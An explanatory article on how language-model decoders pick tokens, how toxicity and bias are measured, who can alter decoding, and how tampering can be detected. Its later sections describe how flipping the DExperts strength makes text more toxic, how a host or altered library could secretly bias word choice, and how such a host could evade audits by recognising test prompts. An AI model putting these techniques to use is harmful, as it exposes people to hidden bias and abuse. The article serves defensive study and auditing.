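# Manipulating a language model's decoder to produce biased or toxic text, and what it means for debiasing

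## How a language model picks its words, and how biased and toxic text is measured

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It does not choose among them. A separate procedure, the decoding algorithm or decoder, takes the probabilities and picks one candidate. That piece joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. (Engineers also use "decoder" for a part of some neural networks. Here the word always means the picking procedure.)

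Whoever controls the decoder can change what a system writes without altering any of the numbers the model learned in training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists safety among the properties that researchers now try to improve this way, since it costs far less than retraining. The same control can also make insulting or stereotyped text more likely. This raises the questions of how far the decoder can push a model towards such text, and what a safeguard placed there can guarantee when the person running the model may be free to adjust or remove it.

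### From scores to probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. For each token v the network outputs a raw score z(v), its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts the whole set into positive numbers that add up to 1:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u

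Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words and is continuing a text that begins "The new neighbour was". "Helpful" has a logit of 1.79, "quiet" 1.10 and "rude" 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

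Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common description of a model as predicting the next best word. The model supplies the three probabilities, and the decoder then chooses which word to write. Different decoders use different methods to choose.

### Taking the likeliest word

Greedy decoding always takes the top candidate:

next token = the v with the largest P(v)

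In the example, greedy decoding always picks "helpful" and never "rude". But because it considers only the next word, it can miss a more probable text. Suppose the most probable word after "helpful" has probability 0.40, while the most probable word after "quiet" has probability 0.90. Greedy decoding then produces a two-word text with probability 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and misses one with probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27.

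Beam search repairs some of this by carrying several partial texts forward at once. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the few with the highest score, where

score = log P(first token) + log P(second token given the first) + …

A beam search that keeps two texts at each step would find the 0.27 route. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output, but it does badly on stories and conversation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that beam search with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell into loops, and that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

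### Drawing at random

The decoder can instead sample, which means drawing a word at random in proportion to its probability. Plain sampling picks "rude" one time in ten. An operator can change those odds before the draw with two kinds of adjustment.

Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they again sum to 1:

new P(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T)

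Dividing every logit by T before the softmax does the same thing. At temperature 1, "helpful" is six times as likely as "rude". At temperature 2, the ratio shrinks to the square root of six, about 2.4, and the probability of "rude" rises to about 0.19. At temperature 0.5, the ratio grows to 36, and the probability of "rude" falls to about 0.02. Very low temperatures approach greedy decoding, and very high ones give all three words nearly the same chance.

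However low the temperature, every word keeps some chance of selection. Truncation removes words altogether. Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens:

new P(v) = P(v) / (total probability of the k likeliest tokens) if v is among them, and 0 otherwise

Top-2 truncation deletes "rude" and shares its 0.10 between the other two in proportion.

| Setting | "helpful" | "quiet" | "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
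| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top-2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed k fits some contexts poorly. After "The capital of France is" almost all the probability sits on one word, and a k of 50 lets in 49 bad candidates. At the start of a story hundreds of words may be reasonable, and the same k throws most of them away. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set S of likeliest tokens for which

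Σ P(v) ≥ p, with the sum running over the tokens in S

and rescales as top-k does. The set then grows and shrinks with the model's certainty. Their reason for cutting anything at all was what they called the unreliable tail: tens of thousands of tokens, each with a tiny probability, which together come up too often and derail the text.

Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order for these settings as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. The order can affect whether a word can be chosen. With p at 0.85, top-p on the original probabilities drops "rude" because "helpful" and "quiet" already cover 0.90. Applying temperature 2 first reduces their combined share to about 0.81, so top-p keeps "rude", whose share rises to 0.19.

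All of these settings act on a word's probability, not its meaning. In the example, the more cautious settings produce politer text only because "rude" is the least likely word. If the text had begun with a quarrel over a fence, "rude" might have had the probability of 0.60. Temperature 0.5 would then have raised it to 0.78, top-2 would have raised it to 0.67, and greedy decoding would have chosen "rude" every time. A decoder can take meaning into account only if something else supplies it, such as a second model whose factors multiply the probabilities.

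### Toxic text and biased text

Toxicity is the degree to which a text is rude, hateful or threatening. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model writes about demographic groups. The two often occur together, but a model can show either one alone.

A model that answered every request with "Go away, you fool" would be toxic, but it would treat all groups alike. A model that nearly always completed "The man worked as" with "an engineer" and "The woman worked as" with "an assistant" would be biased, yet none of those sentences is rude, and a toxicity filter would pass them all. A reader can judge the toxicity of a single sentence, but this kind of bias shows up only when someone compares many outputs.

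Bias in politely worded text is easy to find in real output. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 continue 3,009 sentence openings about arts professions, 4,153 about science and technology, and more about other fields. By their measure of gendered wording, 146 of the science and technology continuations leaned male and 19 leaned female. In healthcare, 43 leaned male and 68 female. The Wikipedia sentences the openings came from leaned in a similar way, with 66 male and 10 female in science and technology, so the model was partly reproducing the slant of its sources.

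Researchers have no agreed formula for bias in open-ended text. According to the survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021), they define it loosely as demographic inequality and then measure a proxy, such as the emotional tone of sentences about each group. Most studies look at bias in how a text describes people. A model can also treat people differently depending on who wrote the prompt or who will read the answer, but fewer studies look at this.

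With any of these stand-ins, an evaluator can report each group's own rate or the gap between groups, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new decoder setting cuts the rate of toxic text about one group from 12% to 8%, and about another from 10% to 2%. The model is now less toxic but more biased, because both rates fell while the gap between them grew from two points to six.

### How evaluators score a text

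Toxicity scores come from classifiers, which are separate models trained on comments that people have labelled. Most of the research on this subject used Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually label a text toxic if it scores above 0.5.

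Researchers disagree about what that number means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that reading after reviewing 241 papers. They found that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. They also found that human labellers were instructed to count a text as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the public definition requires both. Their objection is persuasive for absolute scores. It matters less when comparing two decoders scored by the same classifier on the same day, provided that the classifier's mistakes do not favour one of them. That condition may not hold, because such classifiers over-flag some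 minority dialects.

Perspective scores are comparable only if the texts were scored on the same day, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of prompts about two and a half years after its release, and the number that counted as toxic fell from some 22,000 to some 11,000. A toxicity figure from 2020 is therefore not comparable with one from 2023 unless someone has rescored the older texts. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Substitutes include the open classifier Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and "guard" models such as Llama Guard, but Hartmann and colleagues judge that none of them has both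 a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures.

The simplest stand-in for bias is sentiment, the overall emotional tone of a text. Many studies measure it with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms, applies some rules about context and returns a score from −1 to 1. Researchers choose their own cut-off for calling a text negative. The BOLD study used −0.5, while *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used −0.25, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

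A deeper weakness of sentiment is that a sad sentence can still present a person favourably. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone "known for his kindness" who had died alone. The sentiment is negative, but the reader thinks well of him. A cheerful sentence can also be unflattering, as in "She cheated at cards and her friends had a wonderful evening." Sheng, Chang and colleagues therefore introduced regard, a score of how favourably a text presents the group it mentions. Three people rated each of 360 generated sentences, in which a neutral placeholder hid the group being described, and the researchers trained a classifier on the ratings.

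The distinction between sentiment and regard matters more for some topics than others. Human ratings of the two had a rank correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how people respect someone, but 0.70 for sentences about occupations, because a job title can imply low status even when the wording is neutral. The regard classifier labeled close to 80% of its test sentences correctly, but it was trained on only 212 sentences and tested on 30, all about a handful of groups. Its results are therefore rough, especially for other groups.

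### The prompts

A model needs something to continue, and the choice of openings shapes the result. Two collections recur throughout this literature.

RealToxicityPrompts is the set used to measure toxicity, and the one that Pozzobon's team rescored. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by the scores of the time, so an evaluator can compare how often a model produces toxic text after toxic prompts and after non-toxic ones. The standard procedure is to sample 25 continuations of each prompt and score them all. Sampling evenly across the scale deliberately over-represents toxic writing, so the set works as a stress test but can't be used to estimate how often ordinary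 users would meet abuse.

BOLD (Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset) is the prompt set used to measure bias. Its 23,679 prompts are the first six to nine words of Wikipedia sentences about 43 groups across profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Before scoring, Dhamala and colleagues replace names and group words with placeholders so that these words cannot affect the scores. The toxicity classifier labeled fewer than 0.5% of the generated texts toxic. This may be partly because it missed about a third of the texts that human raters found toxic, but the encyclopedia openings are also mild.

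Groups still differed, and the differences depended on the measure. Across all the texts with prompts about actors and actresses, negative sentiment was more common for men (6.9% versus 4.7%). In GPT-2's texts, negative regard was more common for women (33% versus 28%). In the original Wikipedia sentences, negative regard was rare and slightly more common for men. Whether GPT-2 appears biased against women in this data set therefore depends on the score used, which is a reason to distrust any debiasing result that rests on a single score.

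### Average rates and the chance of one bad output

A safety report may give the share of all outputs that are toxic, which Pozzobon and colleagues call the toxic fraction, or the chance that at least one output in a batch is toxic, which they call the toxicity probability. Evaluators often add the expected maximum toxicity, which is the average toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations.

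A short formula connects the share to the chance. Let p be the probability that a single output is toxic (no relation to the p of top-p). One output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one toxic output in n samples = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, the chance of at least one toxic output is about 18% for 10 samples, 40% for 25 and 87% for 100. Halving p to 0.01 lowers the chance to 22% for 25 samples and 63% for 100. A safeguard can therefore halve the average rate and still leave a user who draws 100 samples likely to see toxic output.

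The formula assumes fresh random draws with the same p each time. Greedy decoding breaks this assumption because it returns the same text every time. The result also depends on how the risk varies between prompts. With an average risk of 2%, if every prompt carries the same risk, 40% of prompts yield toxic text within 25 tries. But if one prompt in fifty always produces toxic text and the others never do, only 2% of prompts yield any, regardless of the number of tries. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 47% of non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts carried equal risk, that would correspond to about 2.5% per continuation. The risk surely varied between prompts, so the true average must have been higher.

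Similar arithmetic applies within a single text, where each token is a draw. Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail of implausible words holds 3% of the probability at every step. Over 500 tokens, plain sampling is then practically certain to pick at least one implausible word. Such words are seldom toxic, but the example shows why small changes to the tail can visibly affect a page of text.

The number of answers sampled per request matters most for rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The two tests differ in both the decoder and the number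 of tries, but the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as samples accumulated, so the number of tries accounts for much of the gap. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that tests with three samples or fewer understate the failure rate for the same reason.

A test that finds no harmful output is correspondingly weak evidence of a low harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes an evaluator who runs 520 prompts, sees no harmful output, and wants to know whether a safeguard has cut the harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is still 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate has fallen to 1 in 2,000, so it is only slight evidence that the safeguard worked. By the same calculation, lowering that ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 prompts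 with no harmful output.

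## Who can change the decoder in systems people use

Someone who types a question into a shop's chat window seldom deals directly with the company that trained the model. The question passes through several stages, and people at each one can affect how tokens are picked. The shop's software adds instructions and settings, often through a library that someone else wrote. It may send the request to a reseller, which forwards it to a company that runs the model on its own machines. An inference program there computes the probabilities and picks the tokens.

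| Position | What this person can change | Who reads the text | Would the reader know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone running open weights (a model whose learned numbers anyone can download) | The whole decoder | That person, and anyone they send the text to | The operator knows, but later readers do not |
| A customer of a hosted interface | Only the settings the provider accepts | The customer, and anyone they send the text to | The customer knows, but later readers do not |
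| A company building a product on a model | The same settings, and which of several answers to show | The product's users | Only if the company tells them |
| A third-party host | The whole decoder for an open model, and less for a closed one that the developer still operates | The host's customers and their users | Not from a single text |
| Someone who alters a shared configuration file or library | Default settings, or the picking code itself | Everyone served by a system that installs it | No, and the operator may not know either |

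Even if the provider accepts no decoder settings, the product company can request ten answers and show only the one it prefers. Users then see a different mix of texts from the one the decoder produced.

### What the closed providers still expose

Closed providers keep a model's weights private and sell access to it over the internet. Besides temperature and truncation, some have offered three other features. A token bias adds a chosen amount to one token's logit, making that token more or less likely. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's token probabilities, don't alter the output, but an outside program can use them to work out what a change in decoding would do. Prefilling lets the customer write the opening of the answer, which the model then continues, so the customer's words replace the decoder's first choices.

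By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had withdrawn many of these controls from their newer models. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers models from November 2026, Anthropic tells customers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Prefilling returns an error. Customers can still choose among five levels of "effort", which control how deeply the model thinks before answering but don't let customers control individual words.

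Anthropic restricted these controls in steps. In August 2025, it introduced a model that accepted temperature or top-p but not both, according to its *Release Notes*. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's cloud, lists the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. From April 16, 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error if code set any of the three controls, Kim reports in *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic kept that rule for Opus 4.8, where any value other than the default fails. In October, it applied similar limits to Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

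OpenAI ties the controls to reasoning, the working-out that a model does before it answers. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to models up to GPT-6.1, customers who leave reasoning on must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their customers lose these controls entirely. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, and the ban does not apply in that mode. The guide gives no rule for token biases. OpenAI did not support them on its earlier reasoning models, according to documentation that a developer quoted in a forum thread, *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*

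Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those two models ignore any custom values for these settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Custom penalties on repeated words cause an error. Developers also report that Google now rejects requests ending in a partly written answer. Ignoring a setting can mislead customers in a way that an error would not. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach notes in a post on the change that a request can still go through even though the controls the application relied on no longer work. When Google Cloud introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon in November, it listed other settings that cause errors but did not mention temperature, top-p or top-k.

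Some of the controls remain available on older models. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default sampling settings. Google still served its Gemini 2.5 models to previous users, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature for one of them. In December 2025, the same documentation described a setting that returns the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. Customers who want these controls can choose an older model, but only until the provider retires it. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to be retired from its own interface on November 30, 2026.

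Hiding token probabilities reduces access to the decoder but does not eliminate it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, a September study of interfaces that return only text. Hiding the probabilities also hampers outside researchers whose debiasing methods need them.

Providers still adjust their own decoders. Anthropic, for example, puts a watermark in Claude's text. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a secret key and the preceding tokens together influence the random draw that picks the next token. Over many tokens, the choices form a pattern that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Moderate to heavy editing removes the watermark.

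The watermark is a working example of a provider steering word choice in text that looks ordinary to its readers, though it has nothing to do with bias. It also shows that safeguards that work through the decoder may become unreliable when customers change sampling settings. For six older models that accept these settings, Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Its newer models, which restrict those settings, have no such warning.

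### Open models and their default files

These restrictions don't apply to a person who has the weights. vLLM and Ollama, two programs for running open models, accept temperature and truncation settings with each request. vLLM also accepts token biases, returns log-probabilities and continues partly written text. Both programs are open source, so whoever runs them can also rewrite the decoder.

Default decoder settings matter because most operators don't change them. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that most requests use the suggested values. They ran 32 open models with vLLM, using the default temperature, top-k and top-p for each. These defaults came either from generation_config.json, a small text file that developers can publish with the weights, or from vLLM itself.

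Anyone who can edit that file can therefore affect a large amount of text. In the earlier example about the new neighbour, changing the default temperature from 1 to 2 would raise the probability of "rude" from 0.10 to 0.19 in every request that did not set its own temperature. Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to spread bias, though, because it makes unlikely words of every kind more probable. Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts more precise settings in the same file, including lists of tokens to forbid or favour. vLLM takes only general settings from it, such as temperature and maximum length.

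An altered library is more dangerous because it contains the code that picks each token. It could leave every default at its published value and still change the probabilities whenever a text mentioned a particular group, so an operator who checked only the configuration file would find nothing wrong.

Cryptographic hashes offer some protection against tampering. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. An operator who knows the correct hash can detect edits made after publication, but not edits made before the publisher computed the hash.

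### Settings that change on the way

A customer's settings can also change by accident between the product and the model. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers, translates settings into the names that each provider expects. According to its documentation, the automatic script for one upgrade writes the length limit for xAI's Grok models under one name, while the library reads it under another. That setting does not affect word choice, but a sampling setting could get lost in the same way.

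Other software changes the settings by design. A function in NVIDIA's guardrails library removes temperature from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models, because most of those models would reject it. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, fills in default values for settings that a customer leaves out, such as a temperature of 1.0, according to its *Parameters* page. For Claude Sonnet 5, it ignores the customer's temperature, top-p and top-k, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

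These changes are public and not meant to cause harm, but because of them, a product's developer can't tell how the decoder ran from the settings in the product's own code alone. Someone with worse intentions could also change the decoder from the same positions.

How much a host can change the decoder depends on the model and on who runs it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude Fable 5.2, and Google Cloud has two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. When Anthropic manages the service, it runs the decoder, and the cloud company mainly handles access and billing. Google also hosts models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The host of an open-weight model can replace the decoder without the developer's help.

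### Deliberate abuse and secret tampering

A person who uses a decoder to write insults knows what the text is, so the victims are the people who receive it. That person could also retrain an open model, find a less restricted one, or write the insults by hand. A safeguard's usefulness therefore depends on how much easier decoder control makes the task, especially when someone wants thousands of different messages.

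Providers can act against a user who manipulates the decoder to produce biased or toxic text only if the text comes from their own service, so they can't act against someone who runs open weights at home. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let resellers and other platforms identify the end customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one abuser without cutting off the whole business. Google Cloud introduced anonymised labels for the same purpose in November.

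Secret tampering exposes people to harm they have no reason to suspect. Suppose an employer uses a writing service for staff references, and someone has altered its decoder so that "brilliant" becomes slightly less likely after a woman's name. Every letter is still polite, and no manager reading a single letter would object to seeing "reliable" instead. The bias appears only when someone compares many letters, and the people described in them may never see one.

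Fewer people could carry out such an attack, because it requires control of the host, the product or their software, but each of them could reach far more readers than someone running a model at home.

Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated deliberate misuse of decoders in experiments, but it is harder to say how often abusers do it in practice. An insult doesn't show which settings produced it, and private operators don't publish logs. There appears to be no documented case of anyone secretly altering a deployed decoder to spread social bias, though several incidents come close.

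The closest precedent involved the decoder itself and was an accident. Anthropic reported in a September 2025 postmortem that a faulty configuration on some of its servers had occasionally given high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters. The fault lasted from late August into early September, and Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the drop in quality that users were reporting. A slight preference for one adjective over another could have lasted much longer, because it is harder to notice than foreign characters in an English answer.

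In May 2025, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the instructions for its chatbot Grok had caused it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This shows that someone inside a company can deliberately slant a service that many people use, although the decoder played no known part in the incident.

Attackers have also tampered with shared machine-learning software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component required by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test builds on Linux could receive the malicious package, which stole private data from their machines. It did not alter any model's output, but an attacker could have used the same route to do so. A biased decoder in a popular library is therefore a realistic possibility, although no case has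 been documented yet.

### How a customer can check a host

A customer can look for tampering by repeating a request and seeing whether the same text comes back. Random sampling normally makes the responses differ, so some services let the customer fix the seed, the number from which the computer derives its random draws. Even then, Google Cloud promises only its best effort to return the same response. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which token is selected when the choice is close, and all the later text may then differ, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering.

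Statistical comparison works with many outputs. The customer runs the same open model on a trusted machine with the promised settings, collects answers from both places, and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution. For one word, the number of draws from the host needed is roughly

n = [ (1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p) ]²

where p is the word's probability under the promised settings and q is its probability after tampering. This number gives an 80% chance of catching a host that has raised the probability from p to q, and a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. About 80 draws would be enough to catch the rise in "rude" from 0.10 to 0.19. A subtler change, from 0.10 to 0.11, would take about 5,700.

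In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured how much two sets of whole texts differed and tested whether chance could explain the difference. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the distortions they tried. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced text whose distribution differed from that of text generated with the weights Meta had released.

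That result is a good reason to check hosts, but it does not show that 11 companies tampered with their decoders. Hosts often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save money, which also changes the output, and a watermark can change it too. The test can detect a difference, but finding the cause takes further work.

A careful attacker could also evade the test. If the altered decoder changes only texts about one group, prompts about cooking and travel will not expose it. The customer would have to include matched prompts about many groups, and even these would fail if the host recognised the test and used the unaltered decoder until it ended. Mixing the test prompts with ordinary requests makes the test harder to recognise.

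Log-probabilities can make comparison easier because the customer sees them directly and doesn't have to estimate them from samples. They are also easy to misread. By default, vLLM reports the model's probabilities before temperature and similar adjustments, so the figures can be correct even when the decoder samples from a different distribution. A dishonest host could also invent them. Still, removing log-probabilities takes a useful tool away from auditors as well as attackers.

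Inference verification checks individual token choices. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the host and a trusted verifier use the same seed. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, recomputes the probabilities at each position, and works out which token the seed should have selected. An honest host will occasionally disagree with the verifier because of rounding when tokens are nearly tied, but a host with different settings will disagree more often or by wider margins.

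The researchers report that the method reliably finds sampling errors. For models that the host had compressed to 4-bit numbers, it separated altered from unaltered output within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main limit is that the verifier needs the weights, the sampling rule and the seed. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these, although the provider could give them to an outside auditor. The customer should also choose the seed, because otherwise a host could try several and report the one that produced the answer it liked best.

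Attested hardware helps a customer check what software a remote machine is running. A special processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program an inspector has examined. This can work for a closed model, since the inspector can examine the code without publishing the weights.

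The signed hash must cover the code that picks tokens and its default settings. If the program reads its temperature from a file outside the protected area, an attacker can edit the file without changing the hash. Attestation also proves only that the expected program ran, so the signature would still be valid if that program had a biased decoder from the start. Someone with physical access to the machine, as a host has, may also be able to forge the proof. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from protected systems on recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000.

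Customers of most closed models can check for changes to the decoder only by comparing outputs. They can send the same prompts to the developer and to another company that hosts the model, or to one service in different months. Similar outputs from two services are reassuring, but both services could have made the same change.

All these methods help the business that buys access to a model, but the person reading the result in a chat window can't use any of them. Even if the host is honest, that business may request ten answers and show only the one that suits it. To detect that, an auditor would have to test the finished product with many pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention, and compare the answers.

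## Steering word choice towards or away from toxicity: the formula and the experiments

Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by a factor before the draw, which gives the decoder information about meaning that temperature and truncation lack. In *DExperts* (short for "decoding-time experts"), Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) took these factors from two extra language models. They designed the method mainly to reduce toxicity, but the same formula can also increase it.

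### Deriving the rule

DExperts runs three models on the same text at once. The base model is the one the operator wants to steer. A second model has learned from examples of wanted text, such as civil comments, and a third from unwanted text, such as rude comments. At each step all three give every token v a logit, written z(v) for the base model, z+(v) for the model of wanted text and z−(v) for the model of unwanted text. The decoder combines them:

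new logit of v = z(v) + α × (z+(v) − z−(v))

The operator chooses the number α, which sets the strength of the steering. Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities as usual.

The effect on the probabilities follows from the definition of softmax. P(v) is exp(z(v)) divided by a total that is the same for every token, so z(v) equals log P(v) plus a constant. The same holds for the other two models, which gives

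new logit of v = log P(v) + α × log(P+(v) / P−(v)) + a constant

The constant drops out, because only the differences between logits matter. What remains is

new P(v) ∝ P(v) × (P+(v) / P−(v))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The decoder still has to divide each value by the sum over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A word more typical of wanted text than of unwanted text has a ratio above 1, and a positive α makes it more likely. If a word is equally common in both, its ratio is 1 and its probability changes only through the final rescaling. Both extra models were trained on online comments, so the features they share, such as slang and short sentences, largely cancel in the ratio, and the difference in toxicity remains.

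The ratio also depends on context, because all three models process the text so far. "Cold" might have a ratio near 1 in a weather report and a much lower one in a description of a neighbour, a distinction that a list of forbidden words cannot make.

### What the strength and its sign do

In the earlier example, the base model continues "The new neighbour was" with "helpful" (probability 0.60), "quiet" (0.30) or "rude" (0.10). Suppose the model of wanted text gives the three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the model of unwanted text gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Dividing the wanted probabilities by the unwanted ones gives ratios of 2.33, 0.93 and 0.05.

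With α = 1, the decoder multiplies each base probability by its ratio and gets 1.4, 0.28 and 0.005. These sum to 1.685, so the probability of "rude" is 0.005 / 1.685, or about 0.003. With α = −1, it divides by the ratios instead and gets 0.257, 0.321 and 2.0. These sum to 2.579, so the probability of "rude" rises to 2.0 / 2.579, or about 0.78.

| Strength α | "helpful" | "quiet" | "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
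| 2 | 0.926 | 0.074 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.831 | 0.166 | 0.003 |
| 0 (base model alone) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| −1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.776 |
| −2 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.989 |

A negative strength reverses the steering because raising P+/P− to the power −α gives the same result as raising P−/P+ to the power α, which amounts to swapping the two extra models. An operator who has installed DExperts to make text less toxic can therefore use it to make text more toxic without adding any components.

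The same strength does not move the text equally far in both directions, though. A standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ new P(v) × log₂(new P(v) / P(v))

In the example it is 0.23 bits at α = 1 and 1.88 bits at α = −1. Suppressing "rude" changes little because the word was already unlikely, but making it the usual choice overrides most of what the base model had learned about the sentence.

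KL also explains why the rule multiplies probabilities. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual goal in training a model on human preferences, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for KL from the original model. The best solution multiplies each original probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the size of the penalty. If the reward is log(P+/P−), this is the DExperts rule with α = 1/β. So, at a single step, no other change to the probabilities with the same KL from the base model raises the average of that log-ratio as much. This should help text stay fluent whether the rule is used to steer away from toxicity or towards it.

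The guarantee weakens over a whole text. An exact calculation would need a sum over every possible response, so Liu, Guo and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time, as DExperts does. This can favour a harmless word that usually leads to an insult a few words later, unless the extra models' probabilities happen to reflect that risk. In their illustration with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the text also began to lose coherence when they raised the strength to ten times its trained level.

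The formula has another weakness, which *CoGate* (2026), a study of secure code generation, identifies in this whole family of methods. A ratio shows how strongly one model favours a token relative to another, but not whether either model is reliable at that step. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 give a ratio of 20, and so do 0.0004 and 0.00002, where the difference may be noise. Unless something limits the candidates, the decoder can promote a word based on two unreliable probabilities.

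### Truncating first

DExperts applies top-k or top-p truncation to the base model's candidates before multiplying their probabilities by the steering factors. In the example, top-2 truncation removes "rude" and leaves "helpful" and "quiet". With α = −1, steering then makes "quiet" the more likely word, at 0.56 to 0.44 for "helpful". No steering strength can bring back "rude", because truncation has set its probability to zero and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

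Without that first step, the formula can make almost any word likely. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula with α = 1 to Meta's Llama 2 models. The wanted model was a small version trained on maths problems whose solutions put an unusual string of four hash signs before the final answer. The large base model had not been trained this way, but when steered it put the hash signs before its final answer more than 99.7% of the time.

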